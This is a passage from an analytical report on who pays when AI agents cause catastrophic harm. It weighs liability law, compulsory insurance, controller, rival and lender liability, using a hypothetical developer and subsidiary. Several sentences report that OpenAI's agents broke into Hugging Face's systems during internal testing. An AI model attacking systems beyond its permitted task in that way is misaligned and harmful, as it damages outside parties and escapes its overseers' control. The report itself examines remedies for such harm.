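The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies to products that are on the market or in commercial use. That directive probably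 wouldn't have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it anyway because it is a company. Centre-right members replied that the EU already has enough rules in its AI Act.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

American states have mostly changed what developers must disclose or which defences they can use, rather than who pays for harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state collects any fines, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation, and neither law gives the warehouse owners a new claim for damages. Two lawyers cited by Slabe concluded that the new state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

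The California law that bars developers and users from blaming an AI system's autonomy has more effect on damages, because it removes that defense for nearly everyone in the chain from developer to user. But it doesn't make a parent company liable for its subsidiary or add another party who must pay.

A state could also limit liability, for instance by excusing developers that publish a safety plan and follow it. That would protect Larkspur more than any subsidiary could, because victims would have no claim even against a single company with $30 billion.

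Congress could override, or pre-empt, all of these laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would create a federal duty of care for AI developers and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators were still negotiating the draft.

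For victims, the wording of the pre-emption clause would matter more than the new duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the law also displaced state tort claims, the warehouse owners could not sue. Judges sometimes read a federal safety law as replacing tort law even when Congress didn't say so. Weil therefore wants any such law to state that tort claims survive. The AI LEAD Act comes close to this by overriding only state laws that conflict with it and letting states give people stronger protection.

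The main civil rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Reaches a parent? | Another payer if the developer is insolvent? | Covers open releases? | Can a contract defeat an outsider's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Through its own carelessness, agency or veil piercing | Only others who are liable | Yes | No |
| Weil's plan | Yes, if it trained or deployed the model | Others in the chain, plus insurers | Yes, for direct misuse | No |
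| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if it designed or owns the model | The deployer, with a gap in the wording | Yes | No |
| EU Directive | Yes, if it made the product or put its name on it | Others in the chain, and optional national schemes | Commercial ones | No |

### Criminal liability

A criminal court can impose penalties that don't depend on how much money a company has. Slabe notes that a conviction could support an order to withdraw a model, or probation that requires the company to run a supervised safety programme. A company with $2 billion might ignore the threat of a $20 billion fine because it can't lose more than it has, but it would have to take seriously the threat of losing the right to sell its product.

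Slabe's proposed offence is modelled on a British law on failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. They wouldn't need to prove that the system, or anyone at the company, intended the harm. The company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Releasing a model publicly would count as deploying it, so the offence would cover open weights. A private contract couldn't waive the offence.

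Larkspur could still try to use its structure to avoid liability. If Larkspur Group developed the model and Larkspur Agents deployed it, each could argue that it had done only half of what the offence requires. The law could prevent this by covering any company that "developed or deployed" the model. An order to withdraw the model would also have to bind Larkspur Group, which owns the weights and could otherwise license the same model to a new subsidiary the next day.

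Individuals are harder to shield from their own liability than companies are. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, that upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' acts without requiring prosecutors to prove that the officers took part or knew. The offence he proposes is aimed at companies, but extending it to executives would give them a reason to be careful however little money the subsidiary had. It wouldn't compensate the warehouse owners, who would still need a solvent defendant or an insurer.

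## Testing rules that guarantee the money

Larkspur Agents has $2 billion, so holding it liable for a $20 billion failure would leave $18 billion unpaid. A legislature could require the subsidiary to have the missing $18 billion, or insurance to cover it, before it runs any agents. It could also make the subsidiary's controller, rivals or lenders pay the shortfall after a failure.

### Requiring a minimum amount of assets

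Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied both ways of securing the money in advance. An asset minimum keeps out companies with too little to lose, but it doesn't make the companies it lets in more careful. If the law required $5 billion, Larkspur Group would have to put another $3 billion into the subsidiary, but the monitoring still wouldn't break even, because under strict liability that takes $10 billion.

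Shavell proves that in his model the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A company with slightly less than enough to cover that harm has nearly the right incentives, so letting it operate does almost no damage, and its business may be worth having.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reach a stricter result for precautions that limit the size of an accident. Suppose a cut-off that limits the damage from Larkspur's failure to $10 billion costs $60 million a year. A company that installs it expects to spend $260 million a year, which is the $60 million plus 2% of $10 billion in damages. A company that skips it expects to lose 2% of its assets a year, counting no more than $20 billion of them. Installing the cut-off therefore saves money only for companies with more than $13 billion. A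 $10 billion minimum, equal to the harm a careful company would do, would admit companies that skip it.

The main objection is cost. If Larkspur Group moved $18 billion into safe securities that returned two percentage points less than its other investments, it would earn $360 million less a year. That is more than the $200 million of harm the agents would do in an average year with monitoring.

Larkspur Group could also meet the minimum on paper. If it lent the subsidiary $18 billion, secured on the subsidiary's own assets, the subsidiary would own $20 billion, but victims would still share only $2 billion. The law should count toward the minimum only the assets that would remain after secured lenders were repaid.

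### Requiring insurance

Insurance can be cheaper because an insurer backs many policies with the same capital. Under the rule Shavell studied, a company's own assets and its cover must add up to the required amount, so Larkspur Agents would need about $18 billion of cover. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the cover would cost $360 million a year without monitoring and $180 million with it. Monitoring would also reduce the expected loss on the subsidiary's own $2 billion by $20 million a year. The subsidiary would therefore save $200 million a year in total, the same as society, so it would buy the monitoring.

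That works only if the insurer can tell whether Larkspur Agents monitors its agents. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge the same premium either way. A policy for the full $20 billion would then remove the incentive to monitor, because a failure would cost the subsidiary nothing. With $18 billion of cover, the subsidiary would still risk its own money, but the $360 million premium would leave it only $1.64 billion to lose. Monitoring would then save it about $16 million a year, compared with $20 million without insurance. Victims would get nearly all their money, but the failure would be just as likely.

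The monitoring is worthwhile if the premium falls by at least about $80 million, which is 44% of the true reduction in the insurer's risk, so the insurer can work with imperfect information. But insurers don't always try that hard to assess risk. Trout cites critics who have found them underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging box-checking.

Compulsory insurance can make a careful company stop taking care. A developer with $15 billion and no insurance would save $150 million a year by monitoring, so it would monitor. If the law made it buy a $20 billion policy from an insurer that couldn't observe how careful it was, it would stop monitoring. It would keep monitoring if the law let it count its own $15 billion toward the requirement and insure only the remaining $5 billion.

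Shavell adds that these requirements tend to be undesirable when a company's victims are its own customers, who can take the danger into account when they decide what to buy. The warehouse owners were not customers, so they could not do this.

### Oil wells and hazardous waste

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy a bond or other private cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on each driller's finances and safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the change to study how much bankruptcy had protected small drillers from the cost of pollution.

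Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the change, while large drillers' showed no meaningful shift, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Shavell's model predicts this difference, since a company that can already pay doesn't need the cover. Some of the improvement came from the drillers with the worst records leaving the market. Many others produced less, and Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

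This is good evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm as well as pay for it. But drillers break rules often enough for an insurer to identify the careless ones. It is much harder to identify careless AI developers when the danger is a rare disaster.

Later research on oil wells shows one way around such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American companies often transfer wells to one another, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. Transferred wells are less likely to be plugged (sealed at the end of their lives). Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that the financial assurances states require are often too low to make companies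 plug their wells. An AI developer could similarly transfer an ageing model, and the customers who still depended on it, to a small company with little cover.

Hazardous waste disposal is a more encouraging case. Hansmann and Kraakman describe an industry of small, thinly capitalized firms in the 1970s. A 1976 law required minimum assets or insurance and more expensive equipment, and a 1980 law let courts hold some parent companies, lenders and customers liable too. Afterwards the industry had fewer, larger firms with substantial capital. Because several rules changed within a few years, the effect of the insurance requirement alone is hard to isolate. Disposal companies also kept using subsidiaries, apparently because parent companies could still sometimes escape liability.

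### The nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power and applying them to AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a limit set by law, and would have to carry insurance.

A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so the cap is less generous to developers than it sounds. If the law capped liability at $15 billion and made Larkspur Agents insure up to that amount, victims of the $20 billion failure would get 75 cents on the dollar instead of 10. If the premium reflected care, the subsidiary would buy the monitoring, because doing so would save it $150 million a year. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, not take more care. He later estimated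 that a company could get at most about $20 billion of coverage, so a cap anywhere near $200 billion would need government money, which he envisages covering losses that private insurers can't.

Making one company exclusively liable reduces litigation costs, and insurers can commit more money when the same accident can't make several of their customers liable. But it could leave victims much worse off if that company is part of a corporate group. If the law treated the subsidiary, Larkspur Agents, as the developer, victims would lose their claims against Larkspur Group, the software firm and everyone else, and would depend entirely on the subsidiary and its insurer.

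Trout expects insurers to act partly as safety regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on insurance for harm to outsiders, and its engineers regularly inspect plants. Nuclear utilities also own a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the company's board and the government regulator about its warnings that had been ignored.

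AI insurers would have a harder job than nuclear insurers. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, but a developer can update a model overnight, and an inspector may not know which of the model's abilities are dangerous.

In his 2025 paper, Trout recommends a narrower mandate covering only catastrophic risks, for which he thinks market pressure is weakest. Ideally, he would have one specialised mutual insure a few major developers.

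### Insurance from a company the developer owns

Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurance companies owned by a business that insure only that business or its group. In his model, insurance reduces harm only when the insurer has better reasons than its customer to prevent accidents. A pure captive has the same owners as its customer, so it has little reason to demand more care than those owners already want.

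A captive insurer may not have the money either. Suppose Larkspur Group set up a captive with $500 million, and the captive sold Larkspur Agents an $18 billion policy. The subsidiary would have its certificate of insurance, but victims would collect at most $2.5 billion, or 12.5 cents on the dollar.

A captive holding a full $18 billion would pay victims, and Larkspur Group would have good reason to monitor because it would lose the money in a failure. So a law that allowed captives would need to require checks on their reserves, including any promises from other insurers to share the loss. A mutual avoids part of the problem because members pay for each other's disasters and therefore want to know how careful each one is.

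### When insurers won't sell the cover

Insurers may not want this business. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as pulling back from AI. Trout notes that policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks he wants covered, and he doubts that a specialised insurer would form without government intervention.

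If nobody sells the required policy, an insurance mandate in effect requires companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Larkspur Group could meet it by moving $18 billion into the subsidiary, but a start-up with $2 billion would have to stay out of the market. Excluding such companies may be right for agents that run power plants, but lawmakers should make that choice deliberately.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict enterprise liability, which makes businesses pay for injuries regardless of fault, could leave potential victims worse off. Many scholars favour this rule for AI because victims will struggle to prove that an opaque system was defective or its maker careless. Geistfeld argues that potential victims often have their own insurance, so businesses would be buying a second layer of cover for the same losses, which would raise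 the total cost of insurance. Potential victims would be worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than that increase. His view may influence courts because he is the Reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

The extra cost could be large. Shavell cites a 2002 study in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. At that rate, getting $200 million a year to Larkspur's victims would cost defendants $476 million. If those victims already had insurance, the extra $276 million would exceed the monitoring's net benefit of $100 million a year. But the objection seems weaker for disasters than for ordinary injuries, because victims' own policies may not cover such large losses.

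Logue, who supports enterprise liability for physical injuries, would reduce the legal costs with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Administrators would award set benefits, and victims would give up their state tort claims for the same harm. Someone would still have to fund the scheme.

### Making the controller pay

LoPucki would let companies hold as little as they like, but would have Congress make whoever controls a company liable for its torts. Larkspur Group controls Larkspur Agents, so it would owe the missing $18 billion and could pay it from its $28 billion. Splitting the company would no longer protect the group's assets, so the monitoring would save the group $200 million a year.

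Small investors would keep their limited liability, but a rich individual who controlled the whole group might not. LoPucki would also hold controllers liable if they own no shares. Under LoPucki's proposal, whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act pays, even if the harm comes later. If Larkspur Group launched the agents without monitoring and then sold the subsidiary, it would still owe damages for a failure two years later.

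In their 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that every shareholder pay the unpaid damages in proportion to their holding. The two rules give the same result for a wholly owned subsidiary. Suppose instead that Larkspur Group owned 60% of Larkspur Agents and public investors owned the rest.

| Rule | Larkspur Group owes | Other shareholders owe |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Nothing | Nothing |
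| Pro rata liability | $10.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Controller liability | $18 billion | Nothing |

Under the pro rata rule, an investor with a $20,000 stake in the $2 billion subsidiary would owe $180,000. Victims might have to pursue thousands of such investors, which LoPucki considers a serious flaw.

The proposals also use different dates to decide who is liable. Hansmann and Kraakman would generally hold liable whoever owned shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that was earlier. This avoids arguments over when a slow-developing harm began, but it lets investors sell before anyone discovers the problem. LoPucki's date, that of the wrongful act, prevents this but could be hard to apply to AI. The wrongful act might be the training, the release or a later decision to skip monitoring, and the company might have had a different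 controller each time.

### What defenders of limited liability reply

The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that investors would find ways around pro rata liability. He expected risky companies to raise money through convertible bonds and similar securities, which behave much like shares but wouldn't carry the liability. He expected the remaining shares to end up with people whom courts couldn't reach, especially abroad. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) set out his argument and answered it in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*

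Hansmann and Kraakman replied that courts could treat such securities as shares when a company used them to escape liability. They thought foreign shareholders were the hardest problem. One suggestion was to require that perhaps 60% of the shareholders in risky industries be people or institutions that American courts could reach, with exemptions for companies that bought a lot of insurance.

LoPucki would instead require foreign controllers to accept the jurisdiction of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. The government would bar controllers who didn't pay those courts' judgments, and could impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them. Exclusion would be a serious threat to a foreign group with a large American business, but much less of one if that business had just collapsed because of the disaster.

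Grundfest's objection has less force against controller liability, because Larkspur Group would lose control if it handed it to a stranger with no money. But the Cambridge Judge Business School warns that rich shareholders facing unlimited liability could hide their assets in trusts or invest through people who have no assets.

Easterbrook and Fischel's worry that business would shift to a small independent rival also remains. LoPucki dismisses this as an argument that neither firm should pay its debts. He is right that it doesn't justify leaving victims unpaid, but controller liability wouldn't give the small rival more money to pay them. Controller liability would need to be combined with compulsory insurance.

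LoPucki builds on a proposal by Mendelson (2002), who concedes in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the rule could discourage useful activities that nobody will insure. Advanced AI may be one of those activities now.

### Avoiding control

LoPucki and Mendelson define control differently, which could decide whether their rules make AI safer. LoPucki's rule requires actual control, so it would give Larkspur Group another reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. Mendelson would hold a shareholder liable for having the capacity to control the company, so Larkspur Group would gain nothing by staying out of those decisions.

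A test based on ownership would be clearer but easier to dodge. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if parent companies were liable only for harm by wholly owned subsidiaries, they would sell 5% of the shares to outsiders. If the threshold were 50%, a parent could keep 49% and still run the company, as long as the other shares were spread among many owners.

Larkspur Group could also give up control altogether by selling the agent business to an independent company with $2 billion and licensing the model to it. Victims would then need another claim against the group, such as the AI LEAD Act's claim against a model's owner.

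### Making rival developers pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the rest of the industry cover what one developer can't pay. He takes the idea from state guaranty funds, which make insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue.

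If five equally risky rivals shared Larkspur's $18 billion shortfall, each would pay $3.6 billion. Victims would recover everything, as long as all five could pay. But Larkspur Agents would still lose only its own $2 billion, so the monitoring would save it the same $20 million a year. The rule makes the subsidiary more careful only if its rivals can observe and influence what it does.

The five rivals would have good reason to fund the monitoring, because it would cut each one's expected payment from $72 million a year to $36 million. If each contributed $16 million, they would cover the $80 million that the subsidiary wasn't willing to spend. But each would prefer the other four to pay, and none would contribute unless it could check that the monitoring happened.

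Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on audits and perhaps form a mutual. To limit moral hazard, meaning the temptation to take risks at someone else's expense, he would normally make the developer that caused the harm use up its own money first. He allows that keeping that developer in business might sometimes be better, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough.

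The rule would work very badly if only the subsidiary's money counted. Larkspur Agents would use up its $2 billion, the rivals would pay $18 billion, and Larkspur Group would keep its $28 billion. If the group had to pay first, the rivals would owe nothing.

The rivals could also protect themselves by copying Larkspur. Shavell cites Boyd and Ingberman's finding that companies liable for someone else's accidents may reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose. A rival that moved its AI business into a subsidiary with few assets might be unable to pay its $3.6 billion.

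Peer pressure could also break antitrust law. Rivals that agree to delay a dangerous launch are agreeing to compete less, whatever their motive. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Even an unproven claim like this gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of safety talks. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would plausibly be lawful, and suggests writing an explicit exemption into the statute. Leaving the checks to a mutual's inspectors could also help, because rivals wouldn't need to see each other's plans.

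### Making lenders wait, or making them pay

Suppose a bank supplied $1.5 billion of the subsidiary's $2 billion as a secured loan. Under current law, the bank would collect before victims. A legislature could put victims first, or go further and make the bank pay any damages the subsidiary couldn't.

| Rule | Victims collect | Bank's expected yearly loss without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
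| Bank ranks first | 2.5 cents on the dollar | Nothing | Nothing |
| Victims rank first | 10 cents on the dollar | $30 million | $15 million |
| Bank also owes unpaid damages | In full, if the bank can pay | $390 million | $195 million |

Putting victims first would add about two percentage points to the interest on the loan. If the bank could observe the monitoring and lowered its rate in return, the subsidiary would save $15 million in interest and $5 million on its own stake, which is too little to justify spending $100 million on monitoring. The rule quadruples what victims collect, but it can't put more than $2 billion at stake. If the bank can't observe the monitoring, the extra interest leaves the subsidiary with slightly less to lose, as Che and Spier found with their taxi owner.

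Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the law needn't force lenders to give up their priority, because shareholders with unlimited liability could pay them to do so whenever that made sense. Under present law, Larkspur Group has no reason to make such a payment, because victims can't collect from it.

Making the bank liable has a much stronger effect. A bank that could observe how much care the borrower took would insist on the monitoring, because it would save the bank $195 million a year. But the bank would still have to add 13 percentage points to the interest rate with the monitoring, and 26 without it. Most banks would refuse the loan. Hansmann and Kraakman object that such a rule turns lenders into insurers whose policies have no limit, and cuts off credit to companies whose lenders are poorly placed to bear the risk.

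Shavell summarises Rohan Pitchford's work on lenders who can't observe how careful a company is. Making these lenders liable may lead owners to put in more of their own money, which makes the company more careful. But lenders also charge more, which leaves the company with less to lose and so less reason to be careful. Pitchford concludes that lenders should generally be liable for only part of the damages the company can't pay.

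AI companies could avoid a rule written for banks fairly easily by leasing their chips from a special-purpose entity, as xAI has done. Even if the rule covered leases, the entity might own nothing but chips, in which case it couldn't pay victims either.

### Drafting a rule that holds

A rule that applies only above a certain size gives companies a reason to stay below it. Hansmann and Kraakman saw a similar problem in a proposal to remove limited liability from companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, which they expected to produce many companies with 26. A threshold based on revenue or computing power could miss Larkspur Agents, which sells a model that another company trained. It would be safer to base the requirement on what the agents can do and which systems they control. The company that runs agents in power plants would then need cover however small it was, and so would a company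 or nonprofit that publishes a dangerous model's weights, even if it had no revenue.

Whether the law counts assets by company or by group matters just as much, and the right choice depends on the rule. For an asset minimum, counting the group's $30 billion would let Larkspur Agents pass even though victims could reach only $2 billion. The law should count only the subsidiary's assets, unless its parent gives a guarantee that victims can enforce. For shared residual liability, the law should count the whole group's assets, so that rivals don't pay while the parent keeps its money. Under both rules, it should leave out assets that would lose their value in the disaster, such as the model that caused it.

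The requirement also has to start before commercial launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule that began at launch would not have covered them. The requirement must continue after launch, or Larkspur Agents could satisfy the regulator and then pay the money out as a dividend the next day. The required amount should rise when the company gives its agents more dangerous work.

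Victims may also discover their losses long after the company has closed. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would give them six years from discovering the injury to sue. By then, a policy that pays only for claims made while it is in force could have lapsed. A law could make the developer of an open-weight model prepay many years of cover before release, because nobody can recall the model if the developer stops paying premiums.
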